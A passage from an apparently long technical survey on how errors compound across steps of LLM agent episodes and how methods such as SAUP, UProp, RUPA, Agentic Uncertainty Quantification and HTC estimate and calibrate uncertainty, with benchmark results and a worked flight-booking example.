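Local labels are easier to assign, often as soon as the step is over. But if the agent notices the wrong day before it pays, the episode succeeds despite a failed step, so Y no longer equals the product of the step labels. Y always equals that product if the labels instead mark whether success is still possible. However, assigning those labels requires knowing whether any successful continuation exists, which is close to what was supposed to be estimated.

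The second kind of label doesn't always remove the problem with multiplication, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it does. It works in the coin example where the steps need opposite results, because success is impossible from the start and a confidence of 1/2 is no longer calibrated. It doesn't help when both steps need heads. Success is then possible after both steps if the coin lands heads and after neither if it lands tails, so 1/2 is calibrated at each step, but the product is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Once success is impossible it stays impossible, so the probability that the last label is "yes" is already the reliability of the episode, and multiplying it by the earlier probabilities counts the same risk again. Under either kind of label, only conditional probabilities can be multiplied safely.

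### Dependence in two experiments

To measure dependence with exact step labels, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer chains of four unrelated questions, drawn from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). The model answered each chain either in one shared conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each of the four conditions. Because the questions were unrelated, there was little reason to expect correlated errors. The average correlation was 0.089 for mathematics in a shared conversation, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.159, and close to zero in the other conditions. This is only slight evidence of dependence, since just one of the four tests gave a positive result, and that result was weak.

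In the same experiment, overconfidence about whole chains came from overconfidence at individual steps. For the mathematics chains in a shared conversation, the product of the model's stated confidences averaged 0.84, but only 42% of the chains were fully correct. The product of the actual step accuracies was 0.37, so overconfidence at the steps raised the estimate by 47 points, while dependence between steps made the chains about 5 points more successful than independent steps would have been. Multiplication magnifies such errors. A model that states 0.95 and is right 78% of the time is off by 17 points on one question and by 44 points on four.

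A simple correction supports this explanation. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to summary statistics of each chain's confidences, such as the mean and minimum, without modelling any dependence. The expected calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.04 for mathematics in separate conversations and from 0.42 to 0.15 for mathematics in a shared conversation.

Dependence was stronger in the simulated household ALFWorld, where each action changes what the agent can do next. Lin and colleagues ran two models on 134 games with a limit of 50 steps, repeating games so that they could separate the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of the game. ALFWorld includes a hand-coded planner that can work out the remaining steps to the goal from any position, and this gives an exact label for each step. The prefix coupling depended heavily on the label (95% intervals in brackets):

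| What counts as a correct step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining plan gets no longer | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| The environment permits the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| The remaining plan gets shorter | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

With the most lenient label, about 96% of Llama's steps are correct, which leaves few errors from which to measure a correlation. Even so, the product of average success rates was clearly too low for Qwen. It gave a 49% chance of 20 correct steps in a row and a 14% chance of 50, but the actual figures were 62% and 27%. The theoretical limit on the error grew from 0.23 at 20 steps to 0.76 at 50, where it was nearly useless. These figures pool all the games, so they reflect differences in difficulty as well as errors that lead to other errors.

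Lin and colleagues found no other such direct measurement in the 120 papers they examined. The evidence for dependence in real agent loops therefore comes from one simulated benchmark and two fairly small models. Some estimation methods are designed to model this dependence instead of assuming that steps are independent.

### Compounding and repair

Small hazards add up quickly. With a hazard of 2% at each of 50 steps and no way to repair an error, an episode succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Now suppose that the agent catches and undoes 80% of its errors. Only 0.4% of steps then do lasting damage, and the episode succeeds with probability 0.996⁵⁰, or 82%. In general, if the agent repairs a share r of its errors,

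R = (1 − λ(1 − r))^T.

To reach 95% success over 50 steps, the agent would have to repair about 95% of its errors.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task can be before the probability of success drops below a chosen level s. If each step succeeds with probability p and no error can be repaired, the limit is about ln s / ln p steps. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.98, that is 34 steps. Repairing 80% of errors has the same effect as raising p to 0.996, which extends the limit to 173 steps. Small improvements in step accuracy or in repair can therefore make much longer tasks feasible.

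The figures of 36% and 82% depend on strong assumptions:

- The hazard is the same at every step and in every episode.
- Any error that the agent doesn't repair ruins the episode.
- Repairs are immediate and complete, and they use up none of the agent's steps.
- The agent never "repairs" something that was right.
- A repaired error has no effect on later steps.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions by modelling an episode as a chain of states, such as planning or calling a tool, with two end states for success and fatal failure. The agent can move back and forth between the intermediate states, and the model gives the probability that the agent reaches success before failure.

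### Is the hazard constant?

If the hazard is constant, an agent's success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length, so the agent has a half-life. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to results from METR, which evaluates AI models and measures the length of a task by the time a human needs for it. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes. Ord later changed his mind and concluded in 2026 that the hazard declines as a task goes on.

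Such data can't show that, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). In the example of easy and hard trips, the hazard averaged over all trips falls from 10% at the first step to 0.3% at the twentieth, even though no individual trip has become safer, because almost all the trips still without an error by then are easy ones. Zhao proves that a success curve of the kind METR fits, if shallow enough to suggest a declining hazard, could equally come from tasks whose hazards are constant or even rising.

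Running each task several times helps because it shows whether the same tasks keep failing. But interpreting the results as hazards within a task also requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models, on a synthetic task where every step can be checked. In each experiment, doubling the number of steps requested lowered the average accuracy on the first steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. If the same holds for the booking agent, its error rate on ten-step trips underestimates its error rate on even the first ten steps of a fifty-step trip.

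### How often do agents repair their errors?

A repair rate of 80% is optimistic for an agent that has to find its errors alone. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck a running total before each new step. Gemma3 models improved in the early steps, but the checks filled their context window (the limited amount of text a model can process at once) and accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 models that reason before answering barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

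An agent may repair an error too late to finish the task. Lin and colleagues found that in about 60% of the ALFWorld episodes with an error, the agent got back to a position as close to the goal as before the first error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's episodes with an error ended in success. They attribute this to the steps spent on repairs, which left too few to finish the task. Hard games may also be part of the reason, since they cause more errors and are harder to finish anyway. Either way, the share of errors that an agent undoes is a poor stand-in for r in the formula, which assumes that repairs use no steps.

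### Errors that lead to more errors

The idea that one mistake leads to others is older than language-model agents. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Such a program may have a low error rate ε in situations the expert encounters, but one mistake can put it in a situation the expert never demonstrated. Ross and Bagnell showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps T, up to T²ε.

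*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a calculation. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a program that never recovers gets all the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong. With an error rate of 0.1%, this comes to an average of 1.3 wrong steps in an episode of 50 steps and 4.9 in one of 100. A program that recovered at once would average 0.05 and 0.1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the total loss grows only in proportion to T if the program keeps its error rate low in the situations it gets into, and if the expert could recover from them within a few steps.

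A higher error rate after the first mistake doesn't change the probability of an error-free episode, because the hazard covers only episodes that have had no error so far. But it does make repair less valuable. If the agent with a 2% hazard that repairs 80% of its errors has a 10% error rate after it repairs its first error, its chance of success over 50 steps falls from 82% to 66%.

Sinha and colleagues found such an effect in language models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then showed it one word at a time and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers. They edited the model's earlier answers to control how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at step 100. Larger models were more accurate after long histories without errors, but errors in the history still made even the largest less accurate. They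 call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents run on reasoning models, so the effect may matter less for them. But this result comes from keeping a running total, which is a narrow task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that adding text to the context hurt a counter updated at every step far more than it hurt the processing of individual items, so the effect of added text depends on what the model has to track. Sinha and colleagues also read failed episodes from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, although they had no exact step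 labels to confirm this.

Removing errors from the history can help prevent further errors. In the running-total task, models stayed accurate for longer when they saw only the most recent steps. But an agent's mistakes also change databases, and editing the log doesn't reverse those changes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 episodes after an agent had saved a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They measured the share of the next few values that were correct at the end. Adding a truthful note about the error, with the correct value, raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the log as if the agent had saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, even though the models could again see the correct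 value.

The note and the rewritten log differed in other ways besides accuracy, such as who seemed to have written them, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the result. A second experiment also suggests that accuracy matters. When a database change had not taken effect, agents completed 28% of tasks after a message reporting success and 45% after one reporting failure. When the change had taken effect, they completed 49% after the success message and 38% after the failure message. So deleting a wrong reservation from the booking agent's log doesn't fix the mistake if the airline still holds the reservation.

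## How do existing methods carry uncertainty from one step to the next?

The simplest way to combine the uncertainties of individual steps is to average them, which gives every step the same weight. Several newer methods try to use the links between steps, for example when a payment depends on an earlier guess.

On a Friday, an employee asks for a flight to Lisbon "next Tuesday". She means 10 March, but the agent books 3 March, in three steps:

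1. It searches for flights on 3 March. If it ran this step again, it would choose 10 March half the time, so the entropy of the decision is 1 bit.
2. It reserves a flight from the list. It has a 3% chance of picking a different flight on the same day, which adds about 0.2 bits. The airline's reply consists of hotel offers and contains no reservation number.
3. It pays for the flight anyway. It has a 3% chance of using a different company card, again about 0.2 bits.

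The average is 0.47 bits. Another agent might have the right date, hesitate between two search sites with identical fares, and be just as sure about the flight and the card. Its average would also be 0.47 bits, although its hesitation would be harmless. Averages also hide a single serious doubt in a long episode. If the Lisbon booking had 17 more steps at 0.2 bits each, its average would fall to 0.24 bits.

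### SAUP: weighting steps by the agent's situation

*SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces situation awareness uncertainty propagation (SAUP), a method that gives more weight to steps where the episode seems to be going wrong. The paper appeared at a conference the following year as *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

At each step i, SAUP computes an uncertainty Uᵢ, the average of −ln p over the tokens of the agent's reasoning and action, where p is the probability of a token. It also computes two distances, one between the request and the trajectory so far, and one between the action and the observation that followed. Both come from a small language model trained on reading comprehension, and they are large when the two texts have little to do with each other. In the simple version, the weight Wᵢ is the sum of the two distances. After N steps,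 the score is a weighted root mean square:

U = √((1/N) Σᵢ (WᵢUᵢ)²).

The learned version passes the distances through a hidden Markov model, in which the agent is in one of a few unobserved states at each step and may change state between steps. SAUP's three states are on track, moderately off track and far off track. To train the model, people have to label the agent's state at each step of some example trajectories.

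For the Lisbon booking, suppose a step has weight 1 when the agent is on track and weight 3 when it is far off. With equal weights, the score is 0.60. The hotel offers have little to do with a reservation, so SAUP gives weight 3 to the second and third steps, and the score rises to 0.76. SAUP does not detect the wrong date, because a list of Lisbon flights on 3 March matches the request well.

Because SAUP multiplies each step's uncertainty by a weight, it magnifies doubts that the agent already has and can miss an agent that is far off track but completely confident. If the agent had no doubt about the reservation and the payment, both products would be zero however large the weights, and the hotel offers would leave the score unchanged.

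Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP with Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and GPT-4o on three sets of questions: HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia pages, StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Averaging their results over the nine combinations of model and question set shows how much each part of the method adds:

| Score | Mean AUROC |
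|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the final step only | 0.63 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.67 |
| All steps, weighted by plain distances | 0.73 |
| All steps, weighted by the hidden Markov model | 0.74 |

Nearly all of the benefit of weighting comes from the distances, which need no labelled trajectories. The gain varies widely. Replacing equal weights with learned ones raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.79 on StrategyQA with Llama 3 8B, but lowered it from 0.782 to 0.778 on HotpotQA with GPT-4o. Results were less favourable in independent tests of similar rules.

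### UProp: uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

A decision can look certain only because an earlier one has settled it. Once the booking agent has searched for 3 March, it has little doubt about which flight to pay for, but it would have paid for a different flight if it had searched for 10 March. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of each decision accordingly. If x is the request and yₜ the decision at step t, then

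Given an input x, the total uncertainty in the output yₜ at step t is the uncertainty that remains once all earlier outputs are known, plus the information those outputs provide about yₜ: H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σᵢ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), for i = 1 to t − 1. Here H is entropy and I is mutual information. Each term in the sum measures how much yᵢ adds to what x and the outputs between steps i and t already reveal about yₜ.

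The first term is the uncertainty that remains at step t once all earlier decisions are known, which UProp calls intrinsic. The sum of mutual information terms is the extrinsic uncertainty, which comes from earlier decisions. The formula has no terms for observations because UProp assumes that the agent's decisions completely determine what users and tools return.

For the Lisbon booking, the exact split in bits is:

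| | Search | Reserve | Pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Inherited | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The payment inherits 1 bit of uncertainty from the choice of date and 0.2 bits from the choice of flight. The split thus shows that a payment that looks safe on its own depends on a guess. Neither the average nor SAUP shows this. If the agent had instead hesitated between two search sites with the same fares, the hesitation would have been harmless, and the split would reflect that: the reservation would inherit nothing and the payment only 0.2 bits.

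By the chain rule, the entropy of the whole trajectory is the sum of the intrinsic parts alone, which is 1.4 bits here. Duan and colleagues state that the total converges to this entropy, but the total of 3.6 bits counts the doubt about the date three times, once for each decision that depends on it. That total may still be useful in a warning score.

Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every path the agent could have taken. UProp approximates it by sampling:

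1. At each step, sample ten possible decisions, carry out one of them and continue until the episode ends.
2. Estimate the intrinsic part from the probabilities of the ten samples.
3. Estimate the part inherited from an earlier step as −ln Σₙ K(dₙ), where dₙ is the distance between sample n at that step and the decision the agent carried out, and K shrinks quickly as the distance grows.
4. Repeat the whole episode ten times and average the results.

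The estimate in the third item depends only on how much the earlier samples varied. Duan and colleagues assume that similar decisions have similar consequences, which makes the probability of the later decision cancel out of the formula. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether the later decision depends on the earlier one, which the split was meant to measure. The estimate also measures distance by comparing strings, so searches for "3 March" and "10 March" count as close, while the names of two equivalent search sites may count as far apart.

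UProp's correction for episode length causes another problem. It divides the total by the sum over all steps of 1 + extrinsic/intrinsic. The score becomes a weighted average of the intrinsic parts, and inherited uncertainty affects only the weights. Inherited uncertainty can therefore lower the score, because it adds the most weight to steps with little intrinsic uncertainty. With the exact values above, the Lisbon booking gets (1.0 + 1.2 + 1.4)/(1 + 6 + 7) = 0.26 bits, and the harmless choice between two search sites gets 0.40 bits, so the formula as printed gives the harmless episode the higher uncertainty score.

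UProp still did better than simpler scores in the published tests, which used five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3. Its mean AUROC was 0.771 on AgentBench-OS, a set of Linux tasks, and 0.628 on StrategyQA. The best plain average scored 0.748 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points, more than its 2.3-point lead over the best plain average. That drop therefore overstates what the inherited part adds to a simple method.

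### RUPA: links between steps that aren't adjacent

The step that matters most to the present one may not be the one just before it. If a fare search times out at step 2 and the agent repeats it at step 6, the earlier failure is more relevant than whatever happened at step 5. RUPA, short for "relational uncertainty propagation for agents", represents an episode as a graph that contains such links. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, define seven relations between a step and earlier events:

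- sequential: the event just before the step;
- latest: the most recent instruction or observation;
- repetition: a similar action or tool call;
- progression: a step that the present one continues;
- parallel: an alternative approach to the same task;
- feedback: an observation that indicates an error or is empty;
- goal alignment: how closely the step matches the original task.

RUPA detects the relations by comparing texts and looking for cue words, such as "instead" for an alternative and "timeout" for a failure. The page of hotel offers contains no error message, so it might not trigger a feedback link. By default, the method looks back over a window of five steps, so it can link more distant steps only through the steps between them.

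Each link has a weight that depends on its type and shrinks by a fifth for each additional step of distance. Repetition has the highest preset strength, 0.95, and simple succession the lowest, 0.35. RUPA then adjusts the weights of the types using past trajectories, giving more weight to relations whose strength varies more. This requires no success labels, but a relation can gain weight even if it is unrelated to failure.

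At step t, the method combines three quantities:

Rₜ = Uₜ + 0.7Gₜ + 0.3mₜ.

Uₜ is the step's own uncertainty. RUPA estimates it from token entropy for the agent's actions and from signs such as errors or empty results for observations. Gₜ is a weighted average of the uncertainty of linked events, plus a penalty when the present step is barely related to the task. The last term, mₜ, is an average of all earlier scores that gives older ones less weight. Each Rₜ then feeds into later steps.

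Because Rₜ adds each step's new uncertainty to an average of earlier scores, it tends to rise during an episode. If every step has the same uncertainty u and there is no penalty, the score is u at the first step, 2u at the second and between 2.2u and 2.9u at the third. A long episode can therefore get a high score even if no step is unusually uncertain.

Ma and colleagues tested RUPA with six open-weight models on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and GAIA (assistant tasks that require search and other tools). Averaged over the three benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than that of the best competing method for each model. RUPA's AUROC varied far more between models, from 0.58 with GPT-OSS-120B to 0.86 with Gemma 4 31B. RUPA also lost some individual comparisons. With GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, UProp scored 0.72 and RUPA 0.58, although the UProp score came from a reimplementation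 because no official code was available.

The links seem to contain useful information. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random links reduced the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, which is about the same as the AUROC without the graph (0.678).

### Agentic Uncertainty Quantification: keeping doubts in the context

The methods so far calculate a score outside the agent, which never sees it. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write down its own doubts. With every action, the agent gives a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short explanation, and both stay in its context for the rest of the episode. In the Lisbon booking, the agent might give 0.6 and write, "'Next Tuesday' could mean 3 or 10 March." It can then reread this before it pays.

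If the confidence is below a threshold, by default 0.85, the agent doesn't carry out the action. It receives its own explanation with an instruction to address the concern, and generates three alternative proposals, each of which it can revise up to three times. The method scores a proposed action a as

S(a) = (1/3) Σₖ cₖ · [proposal k is a],

where cₖ is the confidence of proposal k and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that two proposals are to ask the employee for the date, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and one is to search for 3 March, with 0.95. Asking gets 0.57 and searching gets 0.32, so the agent asks. When it has been working with only the last five steps in view and the best score is still below the threshold, it loads the full history and tries again. Any disagreement among the three proposals is enough to cause this, since two matching proposals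 can score at most 0.67.

The method needs no training or access to token probabilities, though it does need some validation data for choosing the threshold. But it depends on the agent detecting the problem. An agent whose reasoning never includes 10 March may report a confidence of 0.95 and proceed.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with ReAct, a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, on 140 episodes each of ALFWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop:

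| Agent | Success in ALFWorld | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Doubts kept in context, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection, doubts not kept | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from reflection. Keeping the doubts in the context adds about two points on its own, or three episodes out of 140, which is too few to rule out chance. But it does make the agent's stated confidence better calibrated. In ALFWorld, the expected calibration error of the last stated confidence fell from 0.31 to 0.11 when the agent kept its doubts without reflecting, and to 0.17 when it did both.

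They tried using the last, mean or minimum confidence as the score for a whole episode. For the full method in ALFWorld, the last confidence best separated successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.79 for the minimum. The minimum was better calibrated, with an error of 0.09 compared with 0.17. The best rule therefore depends on whether a developer wants to rank episodes or state a probability. They also derived a rule from probability theory that multiplies the confidences, but the product of stated confidences does not in general equal the confidence in the episode.

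Reflection can also make the agent's initial confidence estimate less accurate. It raised confidence more in episodes that later failed than in those that succeeded, partly because confidence was often already high in the successful ones. In some failures, the agent's reflection had convinced it that a wrong plan was right.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration: learning from finished episodes

All of these methods fix in advance how doubts at different steps should combine. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead learn it from past successes and failures. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), takes the token probabilities from a finished episode and summarises them in 48 features:

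- 19 describe how confidence changes, such as its largest drop between steps;
- 14 describe the first and last steps;
- 10 describe how stable confidence is within steps;
- 5 describe the episode's form, such as its number of steps.

A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability of success, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x contains the features and w and b are fitted to labelled episodes. If the company's records show that bookings often end badly when the agent has low confidence in the first step and high confidence in the payment, the regression could learn that pattern from enough past bookings. Zhang and colleagues used between 165 and 500 episodes from each of eight benchmarks. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, and it agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases they checked.

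On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, HTC raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.71 compared with the average token probability of the last step, and reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.10. Calibration improved most on HLE, a very difficult exam, where the error fell from 0.69 to 0.03. Most of that drop is weak evidence that the 48 features help, since a forecaster that always predicted the average success rate would also have an error near zero. The AUROC on HLE rose only from 0.60 to 0.64.

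The features also look stronger when episodes from different benchmarks are pooled. The AUROC was 0.84 on seven benchmarks combined, but ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 on the individual benchmarks. The five features of form alone reached 0.78. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, and their episodes differ in length, so a calibrator can score well on the pooled data partly by detecting which benchmark an episode came from.

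A fitted calibrator doesn't always work on new tasks. One trained on the factual questions of SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, but on GPQA its calibration error was 0.30, three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA itself. A calibrator trained on seven benchmarks had a lower calibration error on GAIA than one trained on GAIA itself (0.12 compared with 0.14), but also a lower AUROC (0.65 compared with 0.69).

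HTC works only with models that provide token probabilities. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin, in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, use only the text of the agent's reasoning. A language model compares pieces of the text to judge which are more abstract, and a classifier predicts failure from how the level of abstraction rises and falls. The classifier's AUROC was 0.89 for a software-engineering agent, but the signal didn't work on the hardest GPQA questions or on reasoning by Qwen3-30B.

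### Which methods give a probability, and when?

Only HTC fits its output to observed successes and failures. Agentic Uncertainty Quantification outputs the agent's stated confidence, which may be poorly calibrated. SAUP, UProp and RUPA produce scores without a fixed scale, which can be used to rank episodes but can't be read as probabilities, such as a 70% chance of success.

| Method | Data needed beforehand | Output | Usable before the episode ends? |
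|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | Labelled agent states, for the learned version only | Ranking | Yes, with plain distances |
| UProp | None | Ranking | Only in part |
| RUPA | Unlabelled trajectories | Ranking | Yes, tested on partial episodes |
| Agentic Uncertainty Quantification | Validation data for the threshold | Stated confidence | Yes, at every step |
| HTC | Episodes labelled as success or failure | Fitted probability | Not as trained |

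A developer could compute UProp's split during a single run by sampling ten decisions at each step, but the full method also averages over ten complete runs. For the Lisbon booking, that means 300 sampled decisions and ten payments, so the developer could not use the full method on the live booking system.

If a developer uses finished episodes to convert one of the rankings into probabilities, those probabilities may be wrong partway through an episode. RUPA's scores tend to rise with each step, so a score that is typical at step 20 could be unusually high at step 3. HTC has a similar problem because several of its features describe the last step, which is an answer in a finished episode but might be a fare search in an unfinished one. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* suggests applying the same features to partial trajectories. To stop the Lisbon payment, the company would need a calibrator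 trained on bookings cut off just before the agent pays and labeled with how they turned out.

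## How well do these estimates predict which episodes fail?

When researchers compare uncertainty estimates on the same agents and tasks, no estimate predicts failure well in every case, and some give failed episodes higher confidence than successful ones. Much of the evidence comes from τ²-bench, which has 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom customer-service tasks with a simulated user. For airline and retail, a program compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced, so an agent fails if it only claims to have changed a reservation.

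### Averages over a whole conversation

Oh and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 once on each retail and telecom task. At every step they recorded the average −ln p of the agent's tokens, the average entropy over the five likeliest tokens, and the agent's stated confidence. They then averaged each score over the episode and calculated its AUROC:

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
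|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Only GPT-4.1's scores in telecom had a statistically significant correlation with success. Kimi-K2.5 failed just four telecom tasks, so its figures there are unreliable.

Stated confidence may have predicted failure poorly partly because agents were prompted for the probability that their current response or action was correct. An agent can be rightly confident in a fare search and still fail the booking ten steps later. Averaging the estimates also hides when the agent was uncertain. In telecom, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed episodes than towards the end of successful ones. Ma and colleagues also found that neither token probabilities nor stated confidence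 was enough to identify failures in long episodes.

### How the aggregation rule changes the ranking

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested more ways of combining the steps. They used five models (GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) on all three τ²-bench domains and on 200 tasks from BFCL-v4, a benchmark of calls to software functions. For each action they calculated three token scores: the product of the token probabilities, their geometric mean, and a score based on entropy. They then combined each type of score across actions by taking the first, the last, the mean or the minimum.

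Different rules for scoring an episode from the agent's confidence in each action can rank the same two episodes differently. Suppose a booking agent's confidence over four actions is 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 on one trip, and 0.7 for every action on another. The first value, the last value and the mean are all higher for the first trip, but the minimum is lower.

Three scores, four rules and 20 combinations of model and dataset give 240 AUROCs, of which 91 were below 0.5. About half would be below 0.5 if the scores contained no information, so this count alone is a sign of weak scores and doesn't show that they rank episodes backwards. In 21 cases the entire 95% interval was below 0.5, which is stronger evidence of backward ranking. Chance would produce about six such cases, but this comparison is rough because the 240 values aren't independent. Fifteen of the 21 were in telecom.

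The largest difference was for Qwen3.5-9B in telecom, where the product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all actions and 0.23 when taken from the first action alone. A developer could make that first-action score useful by reversing it, but the right direction depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same tasks, the first-action score had an AUROC of 0.64. A developer therefore needs past outcomes from the same agent and the same kind of task before using any of these scores.

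No single combination of score and rule did well across the 15 τ²-bench combinations. The best, the product for the last action, averaged 0.53. Choosing the best score and rule for each τ²-bench combination after seeing the outcomes would have given only 0.62.

Bouchard and Chauhan also tried weighting the steps in a similar way to SAUP, which gives more weight to steps where the episode seems to be going wrong. All the weighted versions averaged about 0.43, as did an unweighted one. This is weak evidence about SAUP itself because the versions weren't faithful copies of it. The recorded episodes didn't separate the agent's reasoning from its actions, and nobody had labelled the agent's state, as SAUP's learned version requires.

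A much simpler predictor, the number of turns in an episode, did better. Treating shorter episodes as more likely to have succeeded gives an average AUROC of 0.66 over the same 15 combinations. We know the total only once an episode is over, so we can't use it to stop a payment, but the token scores in this comparison also came from finished episodes.

### Asking the model again, or running the task again

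Bouchard and Chauhan also had each model read the transcript of its own episode, up to its last action, and judge whether it had succeeded. On BFCL-v4, the P(True) version of this test had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for every model. On the airline tasks it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66.

Another approach is to run the task several times and measure how much the runs agree. They compared one run, in which the model always chose its likeliest token, with three runs that used random sampling. Suppose that the booking agent's main run searches for flights, reserves one, pays and sends a confirmation, all for 3 March. A repeat searches twice, then reserves, pays and confirms, but for 10 March. The six measures of agreement give very different results:

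| Measure | What it compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First-action consistency | The type of the first action | 1 |
| Action-set consistency | Types of action in both runs, as a share of types in either | 1 |
| Action-distribution consistency | How often each type occurs (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) | 0.98 |
| Action-edit consistency | The order of types (1 minus the edits needed, divided by the length of the longer run) | 0.80 |
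| Non-contradiction probability | The closing messages, using a small language model | close to 0 |
| Trajectory equivalence rate | The outcomes, using a larger language model as judge | 0 |

The four measures based on actions miss the difference in dates because they compare only which tools the agent used, not the arguments passed to them. Each measure's final score is its average over the three repeats.

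Trajectory equivalence and action-set consistency most often ranked highest among the six. For Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, trajectory equivalence had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.43 for the model's stated confidence. First-action consistency was usually near chance on τ²-bench, where agents nearly always begin with a message to the user. Over the 15 τ²-bench combinations, trajectory equivalence averaged 0.68, slightly more than the 0.66 from counting turns. Bouchard and Chauhan didn't test whether agreement adds information beyond the number of turns.

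The approaches differ greatly in cost:

| Approach | Extra work per task | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Model judges its own transcript | One model call | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement in actions | Three more episodes | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement in closing messages | Three more episodes, six comparisons by a small model | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement in outcomes | Three more episodes, three calls to a judge | 0.69 | 0.87 |

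The means use the best score of each kind for each combination of model and dataset, chosen after the results were known. This favours token probabilities, which had twelve scores to choose from, over agreement in outcomes, which had one, yet token probabilities still came second to last. The judge cost only $0.002 per task, so nearly all the expense of measuring agreement comes from the extra episodes. For a developer who can't afford them, asking the model to judge its own transcript is the best starting point, if past outcomes show that it works for the task.

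Measuring agreement by resampling single actions takes less computation than resampling whole episodes. For GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan kept each recorded conversation fixed and sampled the next action five times without carrying it out. The best score from this method had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.65 for the best measure based on whole episodes. The agent succeeded on only 12 of the 50 tasks, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

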